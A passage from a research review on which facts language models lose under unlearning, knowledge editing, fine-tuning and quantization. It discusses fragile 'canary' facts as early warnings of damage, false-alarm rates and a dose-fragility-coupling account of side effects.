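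Weakly held facts therefore have a smaller margin to lose and a stronger push against it, which could explain why rare facts were lost first in the pretrained Llama. Fine-tuning on every fact brought both rare and popular facts close to a perfect score, which may have removed most of the popular facts' protection. Other influences could then determine which facts are lost first. For example, if many popular facts share an answer such as France, each step that makes France less likely would help to remove the other facts with that answer. The same interference may have made popular answers vulnerable in the FACTPROP experiments, but it remains a conjecture here.

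### Different methods, different order

In a second benchmark from the same group, changing only the unlearning method reversed whether rare or popular facts were easier to remove from the same model. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, built UNLamb from 11,600 PopQA questions, sorted by the subject's page views. They fine-tuned Llama models on all the facts and then tried to remove the rarest or the most popular ones. The table gives word-overlap scores for the 8-billion-parameter model when each forget set was 10% of the facts. "Others" are facts in neither forget set.

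| Method | Rare targets | Others | Popular targets | Others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| GradDiff | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization removed more of the popular facts, while GradDiff and RMU removed more of the rare ones. GradDiff's pattern reversed when the forget sets grew from 10% to 15% of the facts. Its score on popular targets fell from 0.998 to 0.183, below its score of 0.454 on rare ones.

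Borisiuk and colleagues write that popular facts consistently need more aggressive settings to unlearn, but one of their own learning-rate tests clearly contradicts this. With 15% forget sets and the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent halved the score on popular facts (to 0.499) and barely changed the score on rare ones (0.941).

Unlearning popular facts also appears to damage other facts more, but this is partly because the method removed more of the popular targets. Dividing the drop on other facts by the drop on the targets adjusts for this difference. Under gradient ascent, each point of forgetting on the targets came with a drop of 0.36 points on other facts when the targets were rare and 0.72 when they were popular. Under negative preference optimization, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.27. These ratios are rough because damage may not grow in proportion to forgetting,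 but they suggest that the extra damage from unlearning popular facts also depends on the method.

After gradient ascent on popular facts, other facts about the same subjects scored 0.318, compared with 0.409 for retained facts overall. Facts that shared an answer with the targets scored higher, at 0.564. If damage spread mainly through shared answers, these facts should have scored below average.

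In UNLamb, any difference between rare and popular facts could also reflect how recently the model learned them. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model scored only 0.051 on the rarest 15% of facts and 0.536 on the most popular 15%, so it had just learned almost all the rare facts in the test but had known many of the popular ones since its original training. The smaller Llama models don't help to separate the effects of rarity and recency, because they learned few of the rare facts even after fine-tuning.

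The Gemma results in UNLamb do fit the view that popular facts resist removal. Gradient ascent lowered the score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but the score on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. However, Gemma had only half-learned the rare facts, so we would also expect this result from their smaller answer margins.

### Well-connected facts

Shah and colleagues dispute the conclusion drawn from UNLamb that popular or well-connected knowledge is always harder to remove. In their experiments, as in the two benchmarks, changing the unlearning method could reverse the order of difficulty. Gradient ascent affected well-connected facts most, and also made the model more likely to fabricate answers about them.

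The test with rewritten questions is less convincing evidence of a causal effect. After gradient ascent, adding well-connected names to a question lowered accuracy from 13% to 4%, and removing them raised it from 37% to 62%. But before the rewriting, models had correctly answered 37% of the well-connected questions and only 13% of the others, the opposite of the reported correlation. The rewrites also asked for the same facts as the originals, so they can show that wording affects recall after unlearning, but not that the model stores some facts in a more vulnerable way.

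### Edits after later fine-tuning

Editing methods such as MEMIT can make a model give a new answer almost every time, without the thousands of documents that support an ordinary fact. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers last. They wrote 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new facts into several models, then fine-tuned the models on other material, mostly everyday reasoning questions. Across 254 combinations of model, method and data, the edits usually decayed. The table shows the success rate for 1,000 edits from zsRE, which counts an edit as successful only if the model produces the new answer.

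| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Cheng and colleagues describe the fall from 93.23% to 50.45%, in Llama 2 after LoRA, as the largest. But full fine-tuning harmed the same edits more, and the score for 100 AlphaEdit edits in GPT2-XL fell from 97.2% to 18.0%. GPT-J, by contrast, kept nearly all of its edits after full fine-tuning.

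MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL became slightly more successful after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits written in the same batch can interfere with one another, so that erasing one lets another take effect. In one example, a model had been edited to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, but it answered "United States". After fine-tuning on unrelated material, it answered "English".

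The reported number of successful edits that became unsuccessful doesn't fit the reported success rates. After 10,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, GPT-J had a success rate of 99.1%, and LoRA fine-tuning lowered it by 4.8 points. Yet 22% of the successful edits were counted as becoming unsuccessful. Newly successful edits can't make up the difference, because fewer than 1% had failed before fine-tuning. The two measures must be based on different definitions of success, so the success rates are the safer guide to decay.

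AlphaEdit's edits usually decayed more than MEMIT's during later training. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that AlphaEdit writes its changes in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, to disturb that knowledge as little as possible. Later training can then overwrite the edits without raising the training loss, because little else depends on those directions. This explanation fits the LoRA results for Llama 2, but in GPT-J the two methods did about equally well with 1,000 edits.

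Weaker edits may be lost first. Edits that later disappeared had changed the model's internal states less than those that lasted, although this comparison used only 20 questions of each kind. There is weaker evidence that edits with rare answers are lost first. Cheng and colleagues noticed that lasting edits tended to have common answers, such as "English" or "piano", and that one of the lost answers was "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. But their other examples of lost answers were "Poland" and "Philadelphia", which are not rare. After losing "Philadelphia", the model answered "London" instead of returning to the original "Paris", much as compressed models drift towards common answers.

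A study would have to follow new and old facts through the same fine-tuning to show that the new ones are more fragile. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes close. They used AlphaEdit to write 1,000 edits into Llama 2, then fine-tuned all of its layers, only the edited layers, or only the others. The edits' success rate fell from 100% to 90.6%, 57.8% and 60.3%, respectively. The score on neighbouring facts, which the edits were not meant to change, rose from 72.4% to between 73.2% and 80.3%. The old facts therefore survived training that removed many of the new ones. Their score probably rose partly because the edits no longer interfered with them.

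Freezing the layers that contain edits doesn't reliably preserve them, since training only the other layers removed surprisingly many. Cheng and colleagues argue that when fewer layers can change, each has to change more, which disrupts an edit that depends on several layers working together.

### The original fact behind an edit

An edited fact may also be fragile because the old fact is still in the model and competes with it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that many different ROME and MEMIT edits rely on. They trained a mask, a fixed pattern of weights to set to zero, on 3,000 edits, then applied the same mask to edits not used in training.

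The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited matrix. In three models, this made the original answer more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of the unseen edits. The model's top answer matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases. A mask can only delete weights, so it could hardly have supplied the original answers to facts it was never trained on, and those answers must have survived elsewhere in the model.

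Holmov and colleagues found that an edit sends an unusually strong signal to later attention layers, which then favour the new answer. The later MLPs process the subject much as before. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, the success rate of new edits dropped from 98% to 38%, so most edits seem to need this shared route.

Cheng and colleagues found that MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL decayed considerably under LoRA. Answer margins make this harder to explain, because MEMIT gave its new answers an average probability of 0.61 in that model, compared with about 0.05 for the original answers. Edits should therefore outlast many ordinary facts if a high probability is enough to protect them. An answer can have a high probability and still depend on a narrow set of weights that later training disturbs.

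Compression can also undo a recent change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding the weights can cancel small unlearning updates, because weights that have barely moved may round to the same values as before. A change can therefore be fragile because it is small and recent, even when it concerns one of the most common facts in the training text.

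## Whether fragile facts can serve as an early warning

A developer can't test everything a model knows after each intervention. If some facts reliably disappear before the rest, testing a small set of them could give an early warning of wider damage. These facts would have to fail while other damage is still mild, fail under many kinds of intervention, and indicate roughly how much other knowledge is gone. There is good evidence for some of these properties under compression, but no study appears to have tested a single set of facts across quantization, fine-tuning, editing and unlearning.

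### Choosing canaries by measured fragility

Rarity is a fairly poor guide to which known facts a model will lose. In Wang and Bagci's tests, a fact's survival under compression correlated much more strongly with its survival under random damage (0.58 to 0.71) than with answer frequency (0.23 to 0.37). The correlation with survival under random damage was positive in all 48 combinations of model, task and compression method. It was still 0.51 to 0.63 when they held answer frequency and the answer margin constant, so random damage reveals something about fragility that neither measure captures.

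A developer should therefore choose facts that random damage removes early, whether or not they are rare. Finding these facts takes some work, since Wang and Bagci averaged each fact's survival over 81 to 102 randomly damaged copies of a model. But the questions are short, and a developer would need to run this test only once per model.

The test covered national capitals and school science facts, and compression was the only model change tested. It predicted the order in which facts disappear, but that doesn't show that losing the most fragile ones gives timely warning about the rest.

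For fine-tuning, the base model's loss may be an easier way to predict which examples a model will forget. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* compares examples on which an instruction-trained OLMo2 model had the same loss before it was trained on chemistry. The model forgot about a quarter as much on examples where its base version already had low loss. Examples with the same loss in the current model can therefore differ in fragility.

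Canaries also have to stay out of the training data. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that training on a fact protects it, so a canary in the training set would probably survive while similar facts were lost. Facts in an unlearning retain set are unreliable canaries for the same reason, as are popular anchors that a training penalty protects.

### Estimating losses elsewhere

The loss of some canaries is a more useful warning if it indicates how much the model has lost elsewhere. Wang and Bagci tested whether a compressed model's performance on four calibration tasks could predict its accuracy on twelve others. The four tasks were working out what ambiguous words refer to, answering elementary science questions, choosing solutions to everyday physical problems, and copying a nonsense word.

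The forecast uses their rank-one model, in which each task has a fragility $n$ and each compressed model has a single strength of damage $h$. If a calibration task $j$ keeps a share $c_j$ of its ability above chance, the estimated strength is

$$\hat{h} = \frac{\sum_j n_j L_j}{\sum_j n_j^2}, \qquad L_j = -\log c_j.$$

If an altered model keeps 80% of its ability on a calibration task with a fragility of 0.5 and 45% on one with a fragility of 2, the estimate of $h$ is 0.40. The model should then keep $e^{-0.40}$, or 67%, of its ability on a third task with a fragility of 1. If the intact model scored 85% on that task and guessing would give 25%, the forecast score is 65%.

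The forecast's median error was 0.118 for Wanda and SparseGPT and 0.110 for GPTQ, or 11 to 12 percentage points of accuracy. A baseline that assumed every task loses the same share of its ability had errors of 0.200 to 0.213. The forecast beat this baseline in all 23 combinations of model and method, but missed the preregistered target of 0.10. It probably can't get much more accurate, because two runs of the same random damage at the same dose differed by 0.117.

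A developer may not need to measure each task's fragility in the model being compressed. Using fragilities measured in other model families gave errors of 0.117 to 0.125. This result is for whole tasks, and the fragility of single facts may transfer less well.

Two details limit how far this supports a small canary set. Each calibration task had 300 questions, asked in up to four answer formats, so the forecast used far more than a few dozen answers. The error figures also come from compressed models that had already lost between 10% and 90% of their ability on the typical task, which is too late for an early warning. Among models that kept at least 85% of their ability, predicted and actual losses had rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.65, so the method still roughly ranks losses under mild compression.

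Jin and Ren made a similar forecast for fine-tuning. They started from their matrix of how much each earlier task had damaged each example. For a new task, they measured the damage to only 30 randomly chosen examples and used the patterns in the matrix to estimate the damage to the rest.

Researchers predicted which correct answers would become wrong in an OLMo model trained to follow instructions. They scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if most predicted losses are real and most real losses are predicted. The best method scored 58.16, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. The scores were 43 to 44 on tasks from collections that had not contributed to the matrix.

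A much simpler method came close, scoring 55.81. It gave each task one number for how damaging it is and each example one number for how fragile it is, then added the two. Most of the success in that test therefore seems to come from combining an order of fragility that holds across tasks with an estimate of how damaging each task is, which is how a canary set would work.

Jin and Ren also used the forecast to reduce forgetting, by mixing old examples into the training and choosing the ones with the largest predicted losses more often. This protected other old examples better than choosing at random. In one version, which is the closest thing to a working early warning in this literature, they measured the seeds after only 10% of the training and still got a significant improvement in three of their experiments.

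But the seeds were chosen at random, so the result doesn't show that fragile facts would do better. Fragile facts might reveal the dose sooner, but they could be worse at showing which earlier task the new one resembles, since examples that the model forgets after every task don't help tell tasks apart.

### Signals that need no correct answers

Canaries work only if someone knows the right answers, which is easy for capital cities but harder for much of what people ask a model. Wang and Bagci tested three signals that don't require known answers: how often the model breaks the required format when writing an answer twice, its perplexity on a fixed text, and the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's. For each signal, they fitted the relationship between the signal and lost accuracy on seven models, then tested that fit on the eighth.

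Format failures, perplexity and KL divergence all predicted lost accuracy poorly. Format failures explained 38% of the variation. Perplexity and KL divergence had negative $R^2$ values (−0.88 and −0.15), so always guessing the average drop in accuracy would have worked better. The models' confidence was not much help either, because it fell more slowly than their accuracy.

KL divergence may have failed partly because the same value can correspond to different amounts of change in different models. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* finds that the number of changed token choices grows roughly with the square root of KL, but at a rate that varies fourfold between models and texts. When two compressed models come from different originals and are tested on different texts, comparing their KL values identifies the wrong one as less changed in 11% of cases. Comparing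 total variation, which adds up how much probability has moved between tokens, does so in 1%. For one model and one text, however, nine kinds of damage followed nearly the same curve, so a developer who always tests the same model on the same text could use KL to estimate how many choices have changed. Dutta and colleagues had earlier found that KL correlates with the number of answers that change between right and wrong.

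A count of changed answers can't show whether the model got worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared two 8-bit versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one, 8.7% of answers switched between right and wrong, with no detectable loss of accuracy. In the other, which compressed the stored results for earlier tokens, 9.0% switched and accuracy fell by 0.8 points, a drop that chance would almost never produce.

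Some detectors are also called canaries but have a different purpose. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tests for harmful fine-tuning by comparing a model's hidden states (its internal activations) before and after training on 10 to 30 prompts without labelled answers. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the method separated clean versions from versions whose training data was 1% harmful medical advice. It gave no signal when the added material was harmless or random text. Parekh did not measure lost knowledge, and a detector that does not respond to harmless training could easily miss the loss of facts it causes.

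### The number of canaries and false alarms

The appeal of fragile facts is easiest to see in a simple calculation. If each of $k$ facts independently has a probability $p$ of flipping, the chance that at least one flips is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If flips are independent, a set of 50 fragile facts that each flip with a probability of 0.10 has a 99.5% chance of at least one flip. For 50 ordinary facts that each flip with a probability of 0.01, the chance is only 39.5%, and it would take about 525 of them to reach 99.5%.

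The calculation assumes that the facts flip independently. If all 50 canaries are about the same subject, they may survive or fail together. If they always do, 50 canaries detect the damage no more often than one.

A more serious problem is that an unmodified model's answers also change. Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice on about 25,000 questions, with settings that should always give the same answers, and 1.3% of answers changed between right and wrong. Changing only the hardware or the serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. These changes come from rounding. Computers add long lists of numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition slightly affects the result.

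The model got only 42% of the questions right, and about as many answers switched from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The rerun therefore lost about 1.5% of the previously correct answers, and the other changes lost up to about 3%. Even 1.5% is above the 1% assumed for ordinary facts. At 1.5%, a set of 50 known facts would lose at least one answer in 53% of reruns, even with no damage to the model. Short factual answers may be more stable than the mixed questions in this test, but one lost answer is still weak evidence of damage.

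A developer can reduce false alarms by waiting for several canaries to fail. The table uses an assumed failure rate of 2% per canary in an undamaged model and 10% after mild damage.

| Canaries | Flips needed for an alarm | False alarms | Damage detected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 1 | 64% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 4 | 1.8% | 75% |
| 100 | 6 | 1.5% | 94% |

With a sensible threshold, 50 canaries miss a quarter of the cases, so 100 would be a better minimum. Testing the original and changed models on the same hardware and software also helps, since about half as many answers changed in the plain rerun as in the other comparisons.

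### Facts that are too fragile

The most fragile facts do not necessarily give the best early warning of damage. For example, a model's top two answers might be so close on 1,000 questions that rounding decides between them, and the model gets each question right half the time. One test would find about 500 correct answers, and a second test of the same model would find about 250 of those wrong. If a developer had chosen the 500 as warning signs, half of them would appear to fail even though the model was undamaged. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any set of items chosen because the model barely got them right.

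A test set made up only of facts the model originally answered correctly also interferes with the usual statistical remedy for noise. Kübler and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares the number of losses with the number of gains. Noise alone makes the two equally likely, so 12 losses against 3 gains would be suspicious (chance would produce 12 or more losses in 15 changes 1.8% of the time). But this set can't show any gains, so the test would count all the noise as damage.

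One solution is to choose canaries from several runs of the intact model and then estimate their false-alarm rate from new runs. Another is to add near misses, questions that the model narrowly gets wrong. Noise should turn some of these into correct answers, and those gains can be compared with the losses among the canaries.

Kübler and colleagues' analysis also shows what makes an item informative. The strength of the evidence that a model has become worse is roughly

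$$2\sqrt{Np}\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $p$ is the share that change between right and wrong, and $q$ is the share of those changes that are losses. If 50 questions change 20% of the time and 55% of the changes are losses, the value is 0.3. If another 50 change only 10% of the time but 90% of the changes are losses, it is 1.8. A good canary rarely changes in an intact model and usually fails in a damaged one.

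The formula also implies that removing questions that never change shortens the test but doesn't strengthen the evidence, because $Np$ and $q$ stay the same. Kübler and colleagues tried this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. They ran the intact model ten times with some randomness in its word choice and dropped the questions whose result never varied. The remaining 57% of the questions contained 86% of the changes caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit version that had lowered accuracy. Questions whose results varied with random word choice were therefore also more likely to change under both kinds of compression. This is encouraging for canaries, though some of the changes were from wrong answers to right ones.

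*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model by finding very short prompts, called border inputs, on which its top two or more next tokens are practically tied. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method gave a changed model a higher detection score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, across changes that included fine-tuning, pruning and noise. After a single step of fine-tuning, the figure was 87%.

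They also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider had replaced a Mistral model with a different one, which its public log confirmed.

This is excellent for detecting changes, but a broken tie doesn't show whether a change did any harm. Testers also have to find border inputs again for each model. Prompts that worked for one model were more likely than others to work when another provider served the same model, but hardly more likely to work for a different model.

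Very fragile items are also of limited use as an early warning because the damage soon destroys all of them. The table uses the rank-one model to compare a fragile group ($n = 4$) with a robust one ($n = 0.5$).

| Strength of damage $h$ | Fragile group keeps | Robust group keeps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 67% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 86% |
| 1 | 2% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 37% |

The fragile group easily separates the two mildest doses but can't separate moderate damage from severe damage. Wang and Bagci had the reverse problem when choosing calibration tasks. Their first rule picked four robust tasks, which compression would rarely have damaged enough to measure. Before making any predictions, they changed the rule to pick tasks at regular intervals from the smallest answer margin to the largest.

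### Damage that a fragile set can miss

A set chosen under random damage should work best when the real damage is also spread widely. Fine-tuning, editing and unlearning can push particular answers up or down, and Kaplan and colleagues show why that matters. In the fuller version of their formula for forgetting, the chance of losing a fact depends on

$$\frac{m-s}{\tau},$$

where $m$ is the fact's answer margin, $s$ is how far training raises a newly taught answer relative to the correct one, and $\tau$ is the size of the random disturbance. To a first approximation, only answers that appear in the new facts receive this extra push.

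If a model learns that many invented towns are in Peru, for example, it may also become more likely to answer "Peru" for real towns. With $\tau = 1$, a firmly held fact about a real town, with $m = 3$ and $s = 4$, has a value of −1, so the model will probably lose it. A canary about the author of an obscure novel might have a margin of only 1, but with no push towards a wrong answer its value is +1, so it could survive while the model forgets where many towns are.

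A canary set of only rare facts has a related weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that false updates flipped facts with popular answers more often than facts with rare ones, so canaries with rare answers would have underestimated the damage.

Damage near a target is just as easy to miss. Su and colleagues found that unlearning did more damage to text closer to the forget set, so a model could lose much of a neighbouring subject and still score well on a general set. Canaries with short answers may also miss problems with long ones, since tasks such as mathematics with written reasoning and code didn't reliably keep their place in Wang and Bagci's order.

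Another option is to calculate the risk to each important fact before training. Su and Zhang measure how a fact's margin responds to small changes in the weights during a trial run. They use these measurements to derive an upper limit on the probability that fine-tuning will make the model forget that fact. A simplified version, which assumes that the response stays the same throughout training, gave false assurances in 14 of 112 experiments. The full version held in all 112, including experiments that taught false facts, but it gives no assurance for facts whose response changes too much compared with their margin.

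This is more informative than a canary because it applies to the fact itself. But the training runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps, and the computation needed for the measurements grows with the square of the number of steps. For longer runs, a developer would still have to test a sample of facts afterwards.

### A mixed set

The weaknesses of fragile facts suggest combining them with other groups. The table sketches such a set, which would still need testing.

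| Group | How to choose it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile facts | Often lost under random damage, but reliably correct in the intact model | Detect mild, widespread damage |
| Graded tasks | Spread evenly from fragile to robust | Estimate how severe the damage is |
| Facts with popular answers | Taken from several kinds of question | Detect interference from new facts |
| Facts near the target | Taken at several distances from the edited fact or forget set | Detect coupling |
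| Long tasks | Mathematics, code and instructions | Detect failures that short answers miss |
| Near misses | Narrowly wrong in the intact model | Show how many changes are due to noise |

Most of these groups can be reused for every intervention on the same model. The facts near the target have to be chosen again each time, because each edit or forget set has different neighbours. They also need to be tested in more than one wording, since Krishnan and colleagues found that a model could stop answering questions about a fact and still complete a biography that contained it.

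Evaluators should report the groups separately. If a set has 1,000 questions and the model loses the answers to 20 of the 50 questions near the target, the overall loss is only 2%, although the model has lost 40% of what it knew about that subject.

But checking several groups creates more opportunities for false alarms. Five independent groups that each have a 5% false-alarm rate will produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Kübler and colleagues account for this by comparing the most significant drop in any group with the largest drop that noise produces in simulations. In their simulated tests, this method worked best when the damage affected only one group, while pooling all the questions worked best when the damage affected many.

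## How to divide the blame for side effects

Suppose a developer removes information about the private life of an author, X, from a model, and the model can then no longer name the capital of Palau. The removal caused this loss, because the unmodified model could still name the capital. But if compressing the model or removing information about a different author would have caused the same loss, it has little to do with X.

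Both judgements are right, because each compares the outcome with a different alternative. Comparing the altered model with the original shows whether the intervention did harm. To learn what to do differently next time, the developer needs to compare the outcome with what another method, target or model would have produced.

### Method, target, fact or model

The best reason to blame the method is that it determines how many weights are trained and for how many steps. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that forgetting rose smoothly with both, following a shifted power law. But more steps don't always do more harm. Rinberg and colleagues tested models at eight stages of unlearning. Accuracy fell steadily under RMU, while under ELM it dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered, so the choice of when to stop is also part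 of the method.

The target can matter even when the method stays the same. In an experiment in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, researchers trained a small model on facts about invented people, such as their home towns. Half of the people had answers from one list and half had answers from another. The researchers then taught the model about new people. When the new answers came from both lists, accuracy on the old facts slowly fell to 94% over 1,000 steps. When the new answers all came from the second list, accuracy on the people with first-list answers dropped to 53% within 30 steps, later recovered to 93%, and then declined to 75%. Only the content of the new facts differed, so it must have caused the sharp drop.

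A poorly chosen target can also cause damage without any benefit. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), collateral damage grew with the share of the forget set that the model had never known.

The argument for blaming the damaged fact is that compression and random damage make models lose facts in largely the same order. If the intact model already determines what will fail first, as Wang and Bagci conclude for short answers, then the loss of Palau's capital mainly reflects how weakly the model stored it.

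The remaining possible cause of side effects is the model itself. Wybitul and colleagues varied how much biology shared representations with other subjects, and the same unlearning methods did up to four times as much damage in the model with the most sharing.

These causes also interact. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) applied three unlearning algorithms to the same forget set and found a different pattern of damaged abilities under each. A developer who measures the harm from unlearning a target with one method can't assume it will be the same with another.

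### A simple account

The formula below is this report's own synthesis, not a published result. It takes the rank-one model of compression and adds a term for the target:

$$D_{ij} = h_i\,n_j + k_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the damage that intervention $i$ does to fact $j$, $h_i$ is the dose, $n_j$ is the fact's fragility, $k_{ij}$ is the coupling between the fact and the target, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the noise between repeated runs. The dose is the intervention's general effect on the model, not a count of bits or training steps. Damage is minus the natural logarithm of the chance that the fact survives, so damage of 0.2 means an 82% chance and 1.0 means 37%.

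The model has no separate term because it affects both fragility and coupling. One model's knowledge of the capital of Palau may be less fragile than another's, or its representations of authors and their books may overlap more.

Suppose the developer removes the model's knowledge of author X's private life at a dose of 2, wants to keep its knowledge of the titles of X's books, and averages over enough runs for the noise to cancel out. The numbers in this example are invented.

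| Fact | Fragility | Predicted damage | Observed damage | Owed to the target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital of France | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Capital of Palau | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A book by author X | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

If fragility were the only cause of damage, the book would have a 55% chance of survival, but its actual chance is 17%. The choice of author X accounts for two-thirds of the damage to the book and none of the damage to the two capitals. The model lost the capital of Palau in 63% of the runs in which the developer removed author X, but it would have lost it just as often if the developer had removed an unrelated author at the same dose. Anyone relying on a raw tally would wrongly attribute those losses to the choice of author X.

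### Estimating each part

The developer has to estimate each fact's fragility from interventions other than the run under study. Otherwise, a fact that was damaged because of its link to X would simply look fragile. The estimates can come from random damage to many copies of the model or from a series of unlearning runs with unrelated targets. Doubling every fragility and halving every dose gives the same predictions, so the developer also has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average fragility of a reference group to 1.

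The dose can be estimated from control facts far from the target. If two of them have fragilities of 0.2 and 0.4 and suffer damage of 0.4 and 0.8, the dose is 2. Controls that are themselves coupled to the target distort this estimate. If coupling added 0.2 to the damage each control suffered, the least-squares formula used for the compression forecast would give a dose of 2.6. The predicted damage to the book would then be 0.78, and the estimate of its coupling would fall from 1.2 to 1.02.

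Subtracting dose times fragility leaves a remainder made up of coupling and noise, and one run isn't enough to separate the two. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.6, a remainder of 1.2 is only twice the noise. Averaging four runs halves the noise to 0.3, so the same remainder would be much stronger evidence of coupling.

The developer can check this by adding random noise to the weights of another copy of the model until the control facts are damaged as much as they were in the real intervention, then measuring the damage to the book. If that is also 1.8, the book was more fragile than the developer thought, and author X isn't the cause.

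Similarity to the target is probably a poor shortcut for measuring coupling. Jin and Ren found that similarity between lesson and passage barely predicted forgetting, and some of the patterns they did find are hard to guess. For instance, OLMo forgot less of its text from the programming site Stack Overflow when it learned summarization, and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks.

### Studies with matched controls

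The closest editing study to this comparison is *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026). Anand wrote 1,000 new facts into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 174 unedited facts. The test gave the model a document, which was sometimes false, and measured whether the model favoured the document's answer or the one it remembered. It did not measure whether the model could still recall the unedited facts.

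Anand scored the result by letting the model answer only the questions on which its preference was strongest, gradually adding the rest, and averaging the error rate across these steps. A higher score means the model's confidence less reliably indicates when it is right. For comparison, he added random noise to the same layers, first at the same size as the edits and then at five levels of severity.

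| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Rise in error score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Noise of equal size | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Most severe noise | 37.25% | 26.0 | 0.088 |

Anand concludes that editing does a specific kind of harm that general damage can't explain. The evidence is good for MEMIT, which did more harm than the most severe noise while degrading MMLU accuracy and perplexity far less. For LoRA, the result depends on which of those two measures is used to choose the comparable level of noise. Noise that matches LoRA's MMLU accuracy produces 5% of its harm, but noise with roughly the same perplexity produces 82%. No level of noise in the table matches LoRA on both.

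The result also depends on which side effect is measured. Noise that lowered MMLU accuracy to 56.5%, slightly below the accuracy after MEMIT, reproduced about three-quarters of MEMIT's typical shift towards believing the document, so general damage could account for most of that shift. But MEMIT also made the model treat different facts more alike, shrinking the spread of its preferences on false documents to 62% of the original. General damage could account for almost none of this shrinkage, because the noise left the spread almost unchanged.

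Another of Anand's controls kept the editing procedure but swapped the answers, so that each edit taught the model an answer belonging to a different fact. With 100 edits made by a more aggressive version of LoRA, the swapped answers shrank the spread about as much as the intended ones (ratios of 0.45 and 0.49), so the blame belongs to the training procedure rather than the facts it taught. With 1,000 edits, the swapped answers destroyed the model, and the control was no longer useful. Controls matched by size can fail in the same way. On a Mistral model, the aggressive LoRA wrecked the model, and so did random noise of equal size.

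Fine-tuning offers a cleaner test of whether side effects depend on the direction of a weight change or its size. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, teaching a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model about invented people lowered its accuracy on old facts from 87% to 28%. Removing the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix raised accuracy to 77%, and that direction typically held about 15% of the change's squared size. Subtracting a random pattern of the same size as the removed part left accuracy at 28%.

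Removing that direction also erased some of what the model had just learned. Later in training, accuracy on the new facts fell from 90% to 40%. To check that they had not merely undone the training, the researchers trained the model on facts about real products and compared versions with equal accuracy on the new facts. At 34% accuracy on the new facts, the version without the strongest direction still got 88% of the old facts right, compared with 73% for the ordinary version.

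Su and colleagues compared many unlearning targets under one method with fixed settings. They found that some domains were more vulnerable than others, that the target's own domain suffered extra damage, and that some forget domains caused wider damage than others. These patterns correspond to fragility, coupling and dose, so their data could be used to fit the formula, although they did not divide the damage this way.

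It is less clear how much the choice of target changed the damage. Su and colleagues report a 2.15-fold spread across the 100 forget sets for Llama under gradient ascent. But they also give 2.15 as the ratio of average damage on the forget set to average damage on distant domains. That ratio matches the averages (5.20 divided by 2.42), so one of the two uses of the figure may be a mistake.

No study appears to have estimated dose, fragility and coupling together for individual facts.

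### When the parts do not add up

Some evidence supports multiplying dose by fragility, as the formula does. When Jin and Ren forecast forgetting, multiplying the numbers for task and example gave smaller errors than adding them in six of eight comparisons. Multiplying reduced the error by 22% and 30% for the MPT model, but by less than 4% for the base OLMo models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication, because their multiplying method could also combine several products, which lets it capture some coupling between task and example.

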